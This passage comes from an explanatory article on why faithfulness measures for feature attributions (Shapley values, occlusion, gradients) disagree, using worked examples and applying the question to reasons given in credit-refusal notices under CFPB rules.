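The last two kinds of knowledge are alternatives, and each is added only to the prediction. Both methods give x₁ the same score, but the gradient narrows the range of possible outputs far more near the input, and occlusion narrows it far more near the baseline. The widths of these ranges are all in the units of the output, so they can be compared, and an analyst could also calculate them for a rule or a counterfactual.

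The ranking still depends on where the user wants to predict, and the widths depend on the assumed limits. If the slope could change by 300 per unit instead of 30, the gradient would leave a range of 8.4 to 10.8 at the nearby point, which is more than half as wide as the range from the prediction alone. With no limits on the slope, any output would be possible at both points under either score.

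## How should a measure be chosen when measures disagree?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two standard measures of faithfulness, can disagree about whether the Shapley value or occlusion better explains a prediction. For the earlier model 15 × max(x₁, x₂) + 6x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the baseline, the Shapley value ranks x₁ first, tied with x₂, and occlusion ranks x₃ first. Removing x₁ leaves the output at 21, while removing x₃ lowers it by 6, so occlusion scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only x₁ gives an output of 15, while keeping only x₃ gives 6, so the Shapley value scores better on sufficiency.

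### Measures that reverse each other's rankings

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they put the same two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using a model with four features. Its output is 20 when all four are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here covers only these single removals, while the other two measures use the top two features of each explanation:

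| Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure, and the one with a perfect infidelity score is worst on the other two. The model is ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

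The definition requires only one reversal, so it doesn't show how often two measures conflict in practice. The benchmark results suggest that conflicts are common, since occlusion came third on one removal test and fifteenth on another.

### The three parts of a measure

To explain such reversals, Shanklin and colleagues write their division of a measure into comparisons, assessments and a combining rule as a formula:

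F(e) = A[ℓ(x′)], with x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of altered inputs x′, ℓ is the assessment and A is the combining rule, usually the mean. Several conditions keep the parts separate. The analyst may not run the model again to decide which altered inputs to use. The assessment may use the model's output only at the original input and at x′. When the assessments are single numbers, raising one must never lower the combined value. The rewritten measure must also rank every pair of explanations as the original does.

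Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form and sort them into three groups. Correspondence measures check whether the scores match changes in the output. Dependence measures check whether changing the top-ranked features moves the output. Retained-support measures check whether the top-ranked features are enough to keep the output high, or whether changing the others has little effect. The last column of the table applies each measure to the running example, f = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂² at (1, 1), and gives the feature that an explanation should rank first to score better:

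| Group | Measure | Change to the input | Favorable response | Better first feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Any chosen change | Output changes as predicted | Depends on the change |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Larger drops for sets with higher total scores | x₁ |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Large drop | x₁ |
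| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top features removed step by step | Large drop | x₁ |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top features | Large change in either direction | x₂ |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only top features kept | High output | x₁ |
| Retained support | Insertion | Top features restored step by step | High output | x₁ |
| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Small change | x₂ |

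When faithfulness correlation removes one feature at a time, it compares the model's output at (1, 1) with its outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The assessment of each removal is a pair of numbers, the drop in output and the removed feature's score. The pairs are (9, 6) and (6, 3) for the Shapley value, and (9, 9) and (6, 12) for the gradient. The combining rule is the correlation between the two numbers across the pairs, which is 1 for the Shapley value and −1 for the gradient.

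The area over the perturbation curve is the mean drop in output from removing the top k features, taken over each k from 0 upwards. If x₁ ranks first, the drops are 0, 9 and 9, so the mean is 6. If x₂ ranks first, the drops are 0, 6 and 9, so the mean is 5. Comprehensiveness also assesses the drop in output and differs only in making the comparison at a single k.

The prediction gap on unimportant features, from OpenXAI, adds noise to every feature outside the top k. Its assessment is the size of the change in output, negated so that smaller changes score higher, and its combining rule is again the mean. With k = 1, if an explanation ranks x₁ first, the measure adds noise to x₂, and a step of 0.01 in x₂ changes the output by about 0.12. If the explanation ranks x₂ first, the measure adds noise to x₁, and the same step changes the output by only 0.09. The gradient, which ranks x₂ first, therefore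 scores higher on this measure, while the methods that rank x₁ first score higher on sufficiency, which is from the same group.

So a measure's group is a poor guide to which family it favors. In this example the size of the change matters more. Both measures that add small noise favor the gradient's order, and all those that remove whole features favor the opposite order.

The three-part form covers only measures that keep the model fixed and change its input. This excludes remove and retrain (ROAR), which trains new models, and stability scores such as max-sensitivity, which ignore the model's output. The form also requires an explanation to be a list of single-feature scores or a selected set of features. This excludes interaction explanations, but they look easy to include. The R² test on random masks is 1 minus a mean squared error divided by a constant, so it ranks explanations as a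 mean of assessments does.

### Why measures of the same thing disagree

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement:

- Rival concepts: researchers mean different things by faithfulness, as people do by fairness. For example, one might require that the model's internal computation run through the named features, and another only that removing them lower the output.
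- Different specifications: researchers share a concept, but it is too general to test until someone decides what exactly an explanation should get right.
- Measurement error: researchers want to measure the same quantity, but their procedures miss it in different ways.

Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Better procedures can reduce measurement error, but they can't determine which specification suits a bank or a hospital.

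Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the measures are specified. All eight measures are calculated from the model's outputs at the input and at altered inputs, which is evidence against the view that they rest on rival concepts. The rewritten measures reproduce the original rankings exactly, so the disagreement comes from the quantities the measures define rather than how accurately they estimate them.

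Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite statement can be accurate. The scores (6, 3) are not a definite statement until someone interprets them. They could mean that removing x₁ lowers the output by 6, that x₁ matters more than x₂, or just that x₁ is the feature to look at. The right interpretation depends on what people use the explanation for.

The case against rival concepts is weaker than it looks because the framework partly assumes its conclusion. It covers only measures that judge explanations by the model's responses to altered inputs, which excludes any measure that traces the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to the measures they cover. The dispute over suppressor variables looks much more like a clash of concepts, since one side scores a feature by its link to the target and the other by its use in the model.

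Measurement error probably causes some of the disagreement too. Removal tests can pick up the model's reaction to unusual inputs, and Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that some measures depend strongly on settings their inventors didn't document.

Covering part of a photograph with a black patch is an exact test for an analyst who wants to know what happens when the pixels turn black, but a flawed one for an analyst who wants to know what happens when their information is removed. The analyst's aim therefore determines whether the patch is an error or a specification, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can be either.

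### Reasons for refusing credit

If the right specification depends on how an explanation is used, a concrete use should narrow the choice. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) officially interprets the rule on these notices in *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires the reasons given to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In 2025 it withdrew separate guidance on complex algorithms, but the rule still applies to them.

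The notices have two purposes. Lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their record or correct errors in it.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo propose a procedure for finding the reasons an applicant was declined. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The lender picks a reference applicant whom it would approve and calculates the difference between the declined applicant's and the reference applicant's log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. It then groups closely related features into single factors and uses Shapley values, with the reference applicant as the baseline, to divide the difference among the factors. The factors with the largest contributions become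 the reasons.

In one example, a neural network trained on simulated data gives an applicant a 29.4% probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 25%. The network gives the reference 1.6%. The length of the applicant's credit history contributes 1.93 to the difference in log-odds between the two, recent credit inquiries 1.17, balances 0.13, credit utilization 0.02 and late payments 0. A notice with two reasons would therefore name credit history and inquiries.

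Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this selection as a version of faithfulness correlation:

- The comparisons replace groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, using Shapley weights.
- The assessment pairs the drop in log-odds with the share of the notice's reasons that belong to the replaced group.
- The combining rule is the correlation between the two.

For notices of a fixed length, this measure ranks every possible notice exactly as the average Shapley contribution does. It can't provide independent evidence for the procedure, because the Shapley reasons score highest by construction. It is useful because it makes explicit the choices a lender has to defend. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of them, the reference applicant and the treatment of joint effects.

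### Which applicant should serve as the reference?

A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approved it, so the reference should represent the standard for approval. One of the CFPB's example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. A reference near the threshold also shows applicants where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and the purpose of the notice support such a reference.

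The procedure allows this choice, but the example instead uses a reference with every feature at the 75th percentile, far inside the approved region. The 25% threshold corresponds to log-odds of −1.10 and the applicant's log-odds are −0.88, so the applicant missed approval by 0.22. The contributions explain a difference of 3.24, more than 14 times that gap.

However, the law doesn't require a close reference, since another of the CFPB's example methods uses the average of all applicants. Nair and colleagues also see practical drawbacks in using the nearest point on the decision boundary, because the boundary is an estimate and a reference that varies by applicant is harder to explain to customers.

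Even when the reference must be near the threshold, the main reason can depend on which reference is chosen. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a credit utilization of 53%. Under the same model, delinquency contributes most when this applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but revolving credit contributes most when the comparison is with passing applicants whose delinquency histories are more similar. Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo procedure.

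The choice of reference also affects which families can be included in the comparison. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for this task because a local linear model may fit poorly when the refused and approved applicants are far apart. This objection is much weaker if the reference lies just across the threshold from the applicant.

### How should joint effects count?

The Shapley value splits joint effects equally, so a notice based on it can omit an important factor. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the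 named factors. If the utilization figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

Occlusion gives credit history and utilization 4 each, so it would name both. But if either factor alone is enough to trigger the penalty, occlusion gives both of them 0, as it did with max(x₁, x₂). The scores for the two factors are:

| When the penalty of 4 applies | Shapley value | Occlusion | Harsanyi dividends |
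|---|---|---|---|
| Only if both factors are bad | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0, with 4 for the pair |
| If either factor is bad | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4, with −4 for the pair |

The Shapley scores are identical in the two rows, although the applicant would need to correct one factor in the upper row and both in the lower one. The Harsanyi dividends differ between the rows, but a notice that only lists factors cannot show a score of −4 for a pair.

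The law doesn't settle the matter because it requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to count a joint effect. Splitting a joint effect equally avoids counting it twice, but this supports the Shapley ranking only if "principal" means having the largest share of the difference between the applicant and the reference. The aim of helping applicants find errors that matter is a reason against that ranking. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open and don't examine whether the setting justifies the assessment or the combining rule.

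The best measure could depend on how the explanation will be used. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list of features that will change the outcome, with a scientist studying protein interactions, who would accept some false leads to avoid missing a real interaction. The prediction gap on unimportant features would suit the scientist better than comprehensiveness, because it penalizes an explanation for leaving out features that affect the output.

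### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state their assumptions so that readers can judge them. Their checklist has ten items in three blocks:

- The question: the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed, and the baseline.
- The method: the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling design, the axioms that hold and fail, and the number of samples with the resulting uncertainty.
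- The evidence: whether the scores change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomized, a faithfulness measure and a stability measure, and known failures that may apply.

One example is a short report on TreeSHAP applied to a credit model with 14 features. TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees. The report gives the baseline as 1,000 training cases, includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and states an infidelity of 0.012 for normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

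This model report omits the stability measure that the checklist requires. Its faithfulness measure also suits the method poorly, because small noise tests rates of change, while Shapley values measure contributions. The infidelity of 0.012 is worse than it looks, because it is a mean squared error in a probability of default and so means a typical error of about 11 percentage points. Readers can notice these problems only because the report states the output and the noise, which is a good reason to use the checklist.

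The checklist leaves the choice of measure to the researcher. Infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, insertion, deletion and ROAR all qualify. For the model 15 × max(x₁, x₂) + 6x₃, a supporter of occlusion could report comprehensiveness and a supporter of the Shapley value could report sufficiency, and both would meet the requirement. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This makes selective reporting harder, but it doesn't determine which result to rely on.

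They also propose a check for disagreements between methods. Researchers should confirm that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare the value functions and baselines, and measure the sampling error. They should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. Methods from different families rarely will. For example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can share a baseline, but Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, while the Shapley value changes them one at a time. The check would attribute their disagreement to this difference, but it wouldn't help a user decide which kind of change to prefer.

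### Selecting from a catalog

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, offer a systematic way to search for measures. They reviewed 1,459 papers, found 362 that proposed a measure or a variant of one, and sorted these measures into 41 groups. All of them are automatic measures that need no human participants. The catalog classifies each group by three properties:

- which of seven qualities it tests, such as fidelity, brevity or speed
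- which of five types of explanation it applies to, such as feature attributions, examples or surrogates
- what it requires, on five levels that range from the explanation alone to a specially built test with a known answer

A user identifies the type of explanation, decides which qualities matter most, and then compares the descriptions of the remaining groups of measures. Dembinsky and colleagues advise prioritizing fidelity when in doubt, using several complementary measures, and comparing the results with those of random explanations. The catalog includes retraining and stability tests, which don't fit the three-part form of Shanklin and colleagues.

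For a bank that has to explain one particular model, this procedure quickly rules out tests that retrain the model or need planted answers, but many candidates remain. Of the 41 groups, 25 apply to feature attributions, and 21 test fidelity at least partly. One group, for tests in which the explanation guides the changes to the input, draws on 75 publications. Deletion and insertion both fit that description, yet they can give their best scores to different orders of the same features.

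The catalog also doesn't show which family a measure favors, because it treats gradients and Shapley values as the same type of explanation. LIME belongs to two types, surrogates and feature attributions. An analyst might therefore score LIME by how well its surrogate fits the model but score Integrated Gradients with a deletion test, and the two scores couldn't be compared.

Dembinsky and colleagues did not test how the measures behave in practice. They report that few measures have a threshold for a good score and that researchers have no agreed way to combine measures. So if the Shapley value scores better on one fidelity measure and occlusion scores better on another, the catalog provides no rule for weighing the two results. Averaging them would require weights, which the bank would have to justify by what it wants the explanation to do.
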